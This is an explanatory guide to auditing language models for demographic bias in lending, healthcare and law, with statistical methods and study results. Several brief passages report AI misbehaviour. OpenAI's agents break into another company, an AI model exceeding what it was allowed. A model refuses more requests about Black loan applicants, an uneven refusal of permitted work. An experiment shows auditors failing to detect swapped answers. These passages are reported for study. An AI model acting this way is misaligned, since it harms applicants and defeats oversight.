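# Bias audits of language models in finance, healthcare and law

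## What a bias audit of a language model is

A bias audit is a documented test of whether a system treats demographic groups differently. It provides evidence for deciding whether to buy, switch on, change or withdraw the system. The groups are mostly defined by protected characteristics, which are traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which a law forbids discrimination. Lenders, insurers, hospitals, courts and law firms all work under such laws, and many of them now use language models on files about people.

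The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* defines bias as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes. A model that misreads one loan file in fifty at random is inaccurate but not biased. It would be biased if most of the misread files came from older applicants. *AI Insights* also distinguishes representational harm, such as a stereotype in a chatbot's answer, from allocational harm, where the output affects who gets a job, medical care or money. Audits in finance, healthcare and law deal mainly with allocational harm.

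### From a file to a decision

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from enormous amounts of text, to predict which words come next. The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives much the same description in the glossary of its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026). By predicting words, a model can answer questions, summarise documents and fill in forms, so it can process a loan file.

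*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audited four language models on mortgage applications. Each prompt tells the model to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant and lists nine standard reasons for denial. It then gives the applicant's income, the loan amount, the ratio of debt to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, and the purpose and type of the loan. It ends with the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. The model replies with its decision on one line and the numbers of any reasons for denial on another. It writes "deny" when it assigns a higher probability to that word as the continuation of the prompt, not because someone has written a formula that turns a debt ratio into a decision.

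Each organisation decides how to use the model's output, which can serve as a score or a ranking. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes from children's emergency visits and asked which child was the more urgent case. It chose correctly 73% of the time, and a hospital could in principle build a queue from such comparisons.

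In other settings the model's output is a recommendation. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built and tested a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks applications for company loans against the bank's lending policy. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, first goes through the policy's 90 numbered paragraphs one at a time and extracts the rules that an application can satisfy or break. It then checks the application against each rule and returns one of five verdicts (compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information, manual review required) with a justification from the file. The prototype caught 11 of the 13 exceptions that the bank already knew about in 11 real applications. It also found some that human reviewers had missed, and it raised false alarms. Voboril sees it as support for reviewers, not a replacement. The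 evaluation measured accuracy and did not compare groups of borrowers, so it was not a bias audit.

Comparable tools are already in live use. First Internet Bank of Indiana has AI agents carry out compliance reviews of applicants for government-backed small-business loans, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026), and reviews that took eight to ten hours now take less than one. In Europe, the EBA (2025) reported that 55% of the banks it surveyed were using general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that face consumers. (Agentic AI means systems that use a language model to carry out actions with a high degree of autonomy.)

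A summary affects the decision less directly. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary in the pilot and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between officials with and without the tool, but the pilot was too small to test for differences on every characteristic. The tool went live in April 2026. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). An auditor of such a tool has to examine both the summaries and the decisions, because a fault in a summary does not necessarily affect the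 decision.

Finally, the output may be the action itself. In Utah, the AI chatbot Doctronic renews prescriptions. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors reviewed all of its orders in the first phase and that the company expected to move soon to full automation. No one would then check the model's orders for errors before they affected the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

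### Who audits, and what they can see

Laws and contracts often distinguish between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. One organisation can be both, but a bank or hospital usually rents its model from a technology company. This division of roles largely determines what an auditor can inspect.

The provider's own staff see the most because they have white-box access, meaning they can inspect the model's internal numbers, its training data and the records of earlier tests. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible and independent.

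A deployer's audit team has access to different things than a provider's team does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts all internal teams in a single category with white-box access, which suits a company that trains its own models but fits Erste Bank poorly. The bank controls the instructions, the policy rules and the loan files, but it reaches the model by sending and receiving text through a hosting service. A deployer does have the real applications and the record of what happened to the applicants, which the provider usually lacks.

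Hired auditors get the access their contract allows, commonly a middle level that Vadlamani and colleagues call grey-box. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), this can include the right to query the model and see its output probabilities, the results and test data of earlier evaluations, internal reports, and attendance at meetings. The terms can also be restrictive. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the outside investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. This was a security investigation, but bias auditors can face similar conditions.

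An uninvited outside auditor, typically an academic, a journalist or a campaign group, has black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues worked without any lender's cooperation, using public records of mortgage applications to run 267,936 evaluations of four freely downloadable models on a university computer. Because the models were open, they could in principle have examined the models' internals too. They could not see any lender's system, with its instructions and human reviewers, so their findings concern the models and not a particular bank.

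Access to a model's internals may not matter much for measuring a gap between groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the difference between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error of that estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided that the auditor's estimating method was powerful enough to use them. Access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Internal access added little because the gap is calculated from outputs alone. These were toy models with five input values, though, and a language model may behave differently. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used language models' internals to test them and often found substantial bias where input-output tests had shown little.

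Black-box auditors also must trust that the answers are genuine. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction detected these swaps no better than chance.

### A lender as the running example

Suppose a lender takes applications for personal loans. Each application contains a form, bank statements and a paragraph in which the applicant explains the request. The lender sends these, together with its lending policy, to a language model from an outside provider. The model returns "approve", "refer" or "deny", with reasons. Approved applicants receive an offer, referred ones go to a human underwriter, and denied ones get a letter that repeats the model's reasons.

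An audit of this lender's model can ask four questions:

- **Does the group itself change the answer?** The auditor checks whether the same applicant would get a different decision if only the sign of their group changed, which is the idea behind the paired-input test.
- **Do groups get different outcomes?** The auditor compares how often the model approves each group across everyone who applies, often by means of an impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the highest group's.
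- **Do groups get different errors or reasons?** The auditor checks whether the model turns down people who would have repaid more often in one group, or gives that group's denied applicants different or vaguer explanations.
- **Would the audit give the same verdict if repeated?** The auditor checks whether a second run, on another day or with slightly different instructions, would lead to the same conclusion.

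A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The lender's model might ignore every name and address and still approve fewer people from a group with lower average incomes. It might approve two groups at equal rates while making most of its mistaken denials in one of them.

### Why a credit scorecard is easier

The traditional tool for this lender is a scorecard, a short table that assigns points for fixed facts. It adds points for each year in the current job, for example, and subtracts them for a missed payment. The lender then compares the total with a cut-off. An auditor can read the whole table, and the same applicant gets the same total every time until the lender issues a new one.

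A language model takes in free text. An applicant's written explanation can contain a first name, a foreign turn of phrase or a mention of a church, and any of these may influence the output without appearing as a separate field that the auditor can delete. The output is also text, which the auditor has to sort into categories before counting results. Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of that difficulty by requiring a fixed two-line reply, but real denial letters are harder to categorize.

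The instructions given to the model also affect the result. Agarwal and colleagues ran every application under four versions of the instructions, one plain and three with an added sentence or so against discrimination. The additions did not reliably shrink the gaps between neighbourhoods, and in some conditions they widened them. An audit result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested. If the lender later rewrites the prompt, the audit no longer describes the system in use.

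The same file can also produce different answers on different runs, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random. Auditors can often suppress this variation by making the model always choose the most likely word, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but a live system may not run that way. At Erste Bank, Voboril had the model extract the policy rules five times. It produced 37 distinct rules, of which 33 appeared in every run and four appeared only in some. The 33 included all 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical. That is fairly good consistency for a document assistant, but an applicant whose loan depended on one of the other four rules would reasonably object.

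Voboril's results hold for one version of one model. A provider can update a hosted model or the filters around it without notice, even when the lender changes nothing. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the mix of cases also changes and that users adapt to the system's output. For such reasons, *AI Insights* treats bias as something to monitor continuously rather than audit once.

### Confidence intervals, p-values and many comparisons

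An audit covers a sample of cases, and chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups. Suppose the lender's auditor runs 1,000 applications from each of two groups through the model, and it approves 62% of one group and 58% of the other, an observed gap of 4 percentage points.

A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. Here the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. If auditors repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true gap. More data narrows the interval. With 4,000 applications per group and the same approval rates, it would run from 1.9 to 6.1 points. Narang and colleagues had 228,104 visits, so their interval for the model's accuracy was narrow, 0.73 to 0.74. That interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample and doesn't show whether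 the model would do as well at another hospital, or equally well for boys and girls.

A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. For the lender's 1,000 applications per group, p is about 0.07. With 4,000 per group, it is about 0.0003. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the model is fair, and a high one does not demonstrate equal treatment, since the lender's data at p = 0.07 are still compatible with a gap of eight points.

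The usual 0.05 threshold produces too many false alarms when an auditor runs many tests. Agarwal and colleagues ran 15 tests for each model and prompt, comparing three minority groups in five states. If a model treated everyone alike and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 15 would be about 54%. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value here must fall below 0.0033. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses more real gaps.

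Agarwal and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of reported findings on average. The auditor sorts the 15 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which rises in equal steps from 0.0033 for the smallest to 0.05 for the largest. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts it, and every smaller one, as significant. Under the plain prompt, the gap in denial rates was significant by this test in all 15 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B and in two for Mistral-7B.

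## Equal treatment and the paired-input test

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender commits it by refusing a Black applicant a loan it would have given a white applicant with the same file. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids this on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age.

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when an organisation treats one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The UK's Equality Act 2010 has a similar definition that also covers other characteristics.

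These definitions compare the person with someone who differs in the characteristic but is otherwise in a similar position. In EU and UK law that other person can be hypothetical, which is why the words "would treat" appear. A court judging a human underwriter has to infer how the hypothetical applicant would have been treated, whereas an auditor can test this on a language model by writing that applicant's file and submitting it.

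In a paired-input test, the auditor submits two versions of each file that differ only in the detail indicating the person's group, then compares the outputs. The model treats a file equally if the probability of denial is the same for both versions. The test estimates the average difference between the two probabilities over many files. An average of zero can still hide unequal treatment, for example if the model denies women more often than men for car loans but less often for home improvement loans, so auditors also analyze each type of case separately.

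### From résumés to language models

The best-known predecessor of the test is a field experiment on employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of either white or Black Americans, so differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in callbacks. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15.

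Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they compared average callback rates between groups of names. A language model that handles each request separately retains nothing from the first version when it processes the second, so an auditor can submit the same file under both names and compare the two outputs directly.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They drew up 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, varied the person's age, sex and race, and measured how Claude 2's probability of answering "yes" changed. In some settings the model favoured women and non-white people. Claude 2 is long obsolete, but later audits use much the same design.

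Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, started from real applications instead of invented ones. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), describes the design. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 with both a résumé and a recorded interview. Each model read the job description, the résumé and the interview transcript, summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person.

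Comparing the ratings of the real applicants revealed little about equal treatment. GPT-3.5 gave its top score more often to women than to men, for example, but the women might have been better qualified. Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.

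Across 11 models, women scored slightly higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates generally scored slightly higher than white ones. According to the study's *Supplemental Material*, if an employer had hired everyone above a given score, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. In checks run only on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

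### How to run the test

Suppose the lender from the running example wants to know whether its model treats applicants differently by race.

The auditor draws a sample of real files, say 1,000, to use as base cases. If the sample resembles the lender's usual applicants, the result describes the live system. Borderline files are the most informative, because a model that is certain to approve a file will approve it under any name. An auditor who includes extra borderline files has to weight the results to match the real mix of files before estimating how many applicants the model affects.

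The file must also leave the model something to judge. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the case notes stated the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models copied that score every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of answers, so the pilot could not have detected bias in the models' assessments. The researchers replaced the score with a description of the patient's behaviour.

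To write the group versions, the auditor changes only the demographic cue, here the name. Finding no difference means little if the model doesn't detect the cue, so it is worth checking that it does. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model, in a separate request, to state the applicant's race and sex. When the models gave an answer, it closely matched the intended group, but some weaker models often refused or produced nonsense.

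Both versions should be run with the live system's prompt, settings and answer format. Vohra and Ravikiran found in 2026 that asking for a ranking instead of a rating could matter as much as the applicant's name. Running each version several times gives a better estimate of its probability of denial. Many systems also accept a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so both versions can use the same random draws. Young and Matthews found that sharing a seed made comparisons noticeably more precise for some models and no more precise for others.

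For each file, the auditor takes the model's denial rate across runs for the minority version and subtracts its denial rate for the majority version. The estimated gap is the mean of these differences. Averaging over many files makes small gaps detectable. In early trials by Gaebler and colleagues, ratings of a single application varied randomly by around half a point, but the researchers judged their sample large enough to detect average differences of a tenth of a point.

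McNemar's test is the standard way to test the gap between versions when each version is run once and the outcome is yes or no. With several runs, the auditor can average the results for each file and use a sign-flip test. If the group makes no difference, each file's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. A computer flips the signs at random many thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of trials in which the mean gap is at least as large as the observed one. The number of files limits how small the p-value can be, however many runs each file gets. Six files allow only 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031, which is too large to remain significant after a correction for even two comparisons.

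### McNemar's test on 1,000 loan files

The lender's auditor runs each of 1,000 files once in a majority version and once in a minority version, with these results:

| | Majority version approved | Majority version denied |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 560 | 30 |
| Minority version denied | 60 | 350 |

The model approved 62% of the majority versions and 59% of the minority versions. The decision was the same in 910 of the 1,000 pairs, so the whole gap comes from the other 90. The model denied only the minority version in 60 of them and only the majority version in 30. The gap is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

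If the group had no effect, each of the 90 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, as with 90 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the result is from an even split. It is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time (chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

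If the same approval rates had come from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants instead of pairs, the p-value would have been about 0.17 and the auditor could not have ruled out chance. Pairing cancels out the differences in income, debt and much else that would obscure a 3-point gap between separate groups.

The table also gives the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changed, which is 9% here. Many audits report this number, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the changes favor one group. If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, the flip rate would still be 9%, but the gap would be zero. Some flips also happen only because the model is unstable, so a flip rate means little without the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer to an unchanged input.

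### Clinical audits

Studies in the United States have repeatedly found that doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. A model that learned from text written in that system could do the same, so hospitals have a reason to run paired-input tests. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested for this bias in 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used 24 configurations, each of which was one model with one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The models answered six cases that the researchers had written and, in most configurations, 50 from Q-Pain, an existing set by a clinical expert. Every case appeared with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes), which the text either stated or implied by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers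 compared the results for each identity with those for a white man in the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study. Correcting within smaller families of seven comparisons left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. The largest was 0.17 points on the pain scale, and one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

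The result is strong for pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The result is weaker for opioids, because in 68 of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of 5 percentage points in how often the model offered one. Many of the cases were also clear-cut. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Young and Matthews did not register their analysis in advance, and they used a single prompt that required short, structured answers. The choice of model had much larger effects than the patient's identity. White men received the high dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

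Omar and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes how they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For LGBTQIA+ subgroups, the excess of mental health assessments was roughly six- to sevenfold. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

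A third audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), examined triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Young and Matthews, who also ran the pain study, used records from a Boston hospital to build 9,346 pairs of short case descriptions that differed in the patient's sex and first name. They then had five models assign each description one of five urgency levels. Swapping the sex and name changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers.

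Those flip rates include changes in both directions. Young and Matthews also report how many flips gave the woman the less urgent level for each one that did so to the man. With a flip rate *f* and a ratio *r*, the net gap against women is *f* × (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which gives the fourth column here:

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men | Net gap against women (points) | Flip rate with name, sex and age removed |
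|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips nearly cancelled out, leaving a small net gap against men. DeepSeek flipped about a quarter as often but had the largest net gap. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10.

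Young and Matthews present the last column as a test of whether hiding demographic details reduces bias, but it can also serve as a rough noise floor. Once name, sex and age are removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips presumably come from the model's instability. If so, most of the flips in DeepSeek and Mistral had nothing to do with the patient's sex. The estimate is rough because removing details can make a model less stable, as may have happened with Nemotron. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, through a different hosting service, and found that 2 of 499 answers changed.

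DeepSeek's skew against women still looks real, because random flips should affect both sexes equally. Its ratio was 2.15 when sex and name were swapped, 1.57 when only the stated sex was changed, 1.02 when the name was replaced with another of the same sex and race, and 1.00 when name, sex and age were hidden.

The three audits are therefore less contradictory than their headline figures suggest. The pain study measured net differences against a noise floor, whereas *EQUITRIAGE*'s headline figure counts every flip. When Young and Matthews counted flips in the pain study, changing the identity typically altered the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did. The sample sizes also differ, and a net gap of 2 points is easy to detect with 9,346 pairs but hard to detect with 50 cases.

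The tasks and groups also differ. Choosing among five urgency levels from a brief note leaves more room for doubt than deciding whether a patient with a broken femur needs strong pain relief. Omar and colleagues varied income, housing and sexual orientation, while the pain study varied only race and sex. Income and homelessness are not protected characteristics under most discrimination laws, so some of the differences they found, however troubling, would not count as disparate treatment. A hospital cannot infer from the pain study that its triage model is fair, or from *EQUITRIAGE* that its pain model is biased. None of the three audits followed real patients whose care depended on a model.

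### When sex or age is relevant

Abdominal pain in a woman of 30 may be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, so she and a man with the same vital signs are not in a comparable situation, and it is medically sound for a model to rank her as more urgent. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases and 22 others with sex-linked complaints, such as testicular or ovarian problems. They kept other cases of abdominal pain, as well as chest pain, where sex can change the likelihood of a diagnosis without deciding it. Some of the flips they counted may therefore be clinically defensible.

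Before anyone runs the model, a hospital can ask clinicians to mark the cases in which sex should change the answer, and in which direction. A changed answer in an unmarked case then counts as possible unequal treatment, while a marked case is a problem if the answer stays the same.

Age is harder to handle because it affects nearly every medical decision. When Young and Matthews removed it along with name and sex, all five models agreed less with the hospital's triage levels, though the drop was small for Gemini. Hiding age from a triage model so that it passes an audit could make the model less safe.

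Auditors should swap one characteristic at a time and judge each result against the rules for that characteristic, product and country, because those rules differ. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets lenders use age in a statistically validated scoring system, provided that they do not count an age of 62 or over against the applicant. A language model reading free text meets that standard only if someone has validated it. In the EU, insurers have had to ignore sex when setting premiums for new policies since December 2012, even where sex predicts claims.

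### Differences that favour a minority

In the hiring study and in six comparisons of the pain study, the models favoured groups that have historically faced discrimination. Disparate treatment is defined the same way for every group, so a lender that approves a Black applicant and denies an otherwise identical white applicant has treated the white applicant differently because of race. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), an employment case, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination.

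Some laws allow deliberate measures to help disadvantaged groups, under set conditions. An unexplained tilt in a model's ratings is not such a measure, since nobody chose its size or its beneficiaries. This is true even if it offsets bias elsewhere, for example in the salaries on which a credit decision depends. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the tilt comes from the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct biases, but they did not test this. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on the study, warns against treating the reversal as a fix for unfairness.

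Auditors should therefore use two-sided tests, which detect gaps in either direction. Every model in the hiring study would have passed a test that measured only harm to minorities.

### "Because of" without intent

A paired-input test shows causation in a simple sense, in that the outputs changed when the auditor changed the cue. US courts use similar reasoning. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described its test for causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

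Causation may not be enough, however. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical in disparate-treatment cases, but added that courts can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone. A language model has no motive in the ordinary sense, and the lender that uses it may not have known about the gap. Lending rules are less demanding, since the official commentary on Regulation B describes disparate treatment as illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate.

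Direct discrimination in UK law does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman. On that reasoning, a model's lack of intent is no defence for the organisation that acts on its output. Even where motive matters, a lender that has read an audit showing a gap and left the model unchanged cannot say it did not know about the gap.

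The test is much better evidence about the lender's system than about any single denial. In the worked example, the model denied only the minority version of 60 files and only the majority version of 30. Those 30 flips came from instability or from quirks in how the model read particular names. If such flips are equally common in both directions, about 30 of the 60 minority-only denials would have happened without any general bias against the minority. An applicant picked at random from the 60 therefore has roughly an even chance of being one of those cases. Running that applicant's file many times in each version, with several names, would give clearer evidence about that denial.

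## Ways of signalling a person's group to the model

A language model receives only text, so an auditor who wants to vary a person's race or sex has to indicate it in the text with a demographic cue. A paired-input test measures the model's response to this cue, not to the group. If a lender's model denies Tyrone's application more often than Connor's, it may be responding to race, or to the income and schooling it associates with the two names.

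Cues differ in what else they convey and in how often they occur in real files:

| Cue | What else it conveys | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | Little, though stating it may suggest that it matters | Race is rare in loan files. Medical notes usually give sex and age, and police and court records often give race too |
| Name | Class, age, religion, foreign origin | Almost every loan file and court record, and medical notes unless someone has removed it |
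| Pronoun | Little beyond sex or gender | Rare on loan forms, constant in medical notes and court records |
| Dialect | Schooling, class, region, informality | An applicant's own explanation, a patient's quoted words, a court transcript |
| Address | Income, house prices, local crime | Loan files and court records, less often the text of a medical note |
| Detail of biography | Class, religion, and sometimes facts that matter to the decision | Personal statements, social histories, pre-sentence reports |

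In a live system, many of these cues act as proxies. A proxy is a neutral-looking fact, such as a neighbourhood, that correlates with a protected characteristic. A lender can delete race from every file and still send the model names and addresses that suggest it. Some proxies have legitimate uses. Credit scores in the United States correlate with race but also help predict who will repay, so a lender cannot simply delete every fact that correlates with a group.

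### Stated labels

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) stated the applicant's race outright in its prompts. The researchers took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public records omit credit scores, so they gave each application three invented scores (640, 715 and 790) and combined each score with "Black" and "White", making 6,000 applications. In April 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, now obsolete, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

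The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same file, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have had to fall by about 120 points to lower the approval rate as much, and by about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much. Both gaps were wider for applicants with low scores.

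Results for other models of the time varied widely. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of each group. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. Auditors should count refusals as an outcome, because discarding the unanswered requests would have hidden this difference.

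Bowen and colleagues then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision. The approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. These results may not carry over to other cues, since similar instructions did not reliably help in the neighbourhood mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that a line reading "Race: Black" makes it obvious which fact to ignore.

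Lenders may collect data on race for monitoring, but US law bars them from using it in lending decisions, so an underwriting model should rarely see an explicit race label. Bowen and colleagues argue that a label is still worth testing because a model ought to find it easy to ignore. But testing with a label can understate bias. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, note that some auditors avoid direct mentions of race because these can trigger a model's safeguards and mask its usual behaviour.

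### Names and pronouns

When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with a name, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the interest-rate gap to 10 basis points. They drew the names at random from a set that other researchers had tested in a survey, keeping only those that more than 80% of respondents perceived as Black or as white. Other name databases record the actual race of the people with each name.

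Either kind of database can confirm that a name is associated with the intended race, but the name may also convey other things. Abeliuk and colleagues cite the name María Quispe, which suggests both ethnicity and social status in Chile. They recommend treating any effect of a name as a response to everything the name conveys. Auditors can partly separate race from these other associations by choosing Black and white names whose bearers have similar levels of education. They should also use several names per group, since a model may respond unusually to one name for reasons unrelated to race.

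Pronouns convey little besides sex or gender, which makes them a good cue for medical notes and court records. Swapping them takes care, because "her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and a single missed pronoun leaves a record that refers to the same patient as both male and female. In French or Spanish, many adjectives have to change as well. "They" is ambiguous, because it can indicate a non-binary person or a writer who did not know the person's sex. Software can find most missed changes, but someone should read a sample of the edited files.

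### Addresses and details of biography

Bowen and colleagues also tested the applicant's city as a signal of race. In each state, they compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black shares of the population, among those with more than 50,000 people. The model's interest rates were 6 basis points higher in the cities with the larger Black share. The difference in approvals was too small to distinguish from chance.

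The small effect may partly reflect a weak cue. The Georgia comparison used Stonecrest, which is 92% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10% Black, but the Montana comparison used Great Falls (1.2%) and Bozeman (0.6%), whose names signal almost nothing about race. An auditor can first check census figures and keep only places that differ clearly in racial make-up but little in income and house prices. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by stating the neighbourhood's minority share in the prompt.

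Biographical details such as a college, a church, a place of birth or a period of parental leave can signal a person's group, but some also bear on the decision. A year of maternity leave explains a dip in income, and a lender may need to know that the dip was temporary. If the auditor deletes the leave from one version of the file, that applicant has an unexplained gap, and the comparison is unfair. Replacing the leave with a year spent caring for a sick parent would be better because that also explains a temporary dip. No standard database covers such details, so auditors have to ask a few people, and the model itself in a separate request, what they infer from each one.

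### Dialect

Changing the dialect alters the wording of the whole text, whereas the other cues usually change a line or a few words. The best-known test is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It adapts a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In this version, called matched guise probing, the models read tweets in African American English or standard American English and made predictions about the writers. One set contained 2,019 pairs of texts with the same meaning in both dialects. The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4.

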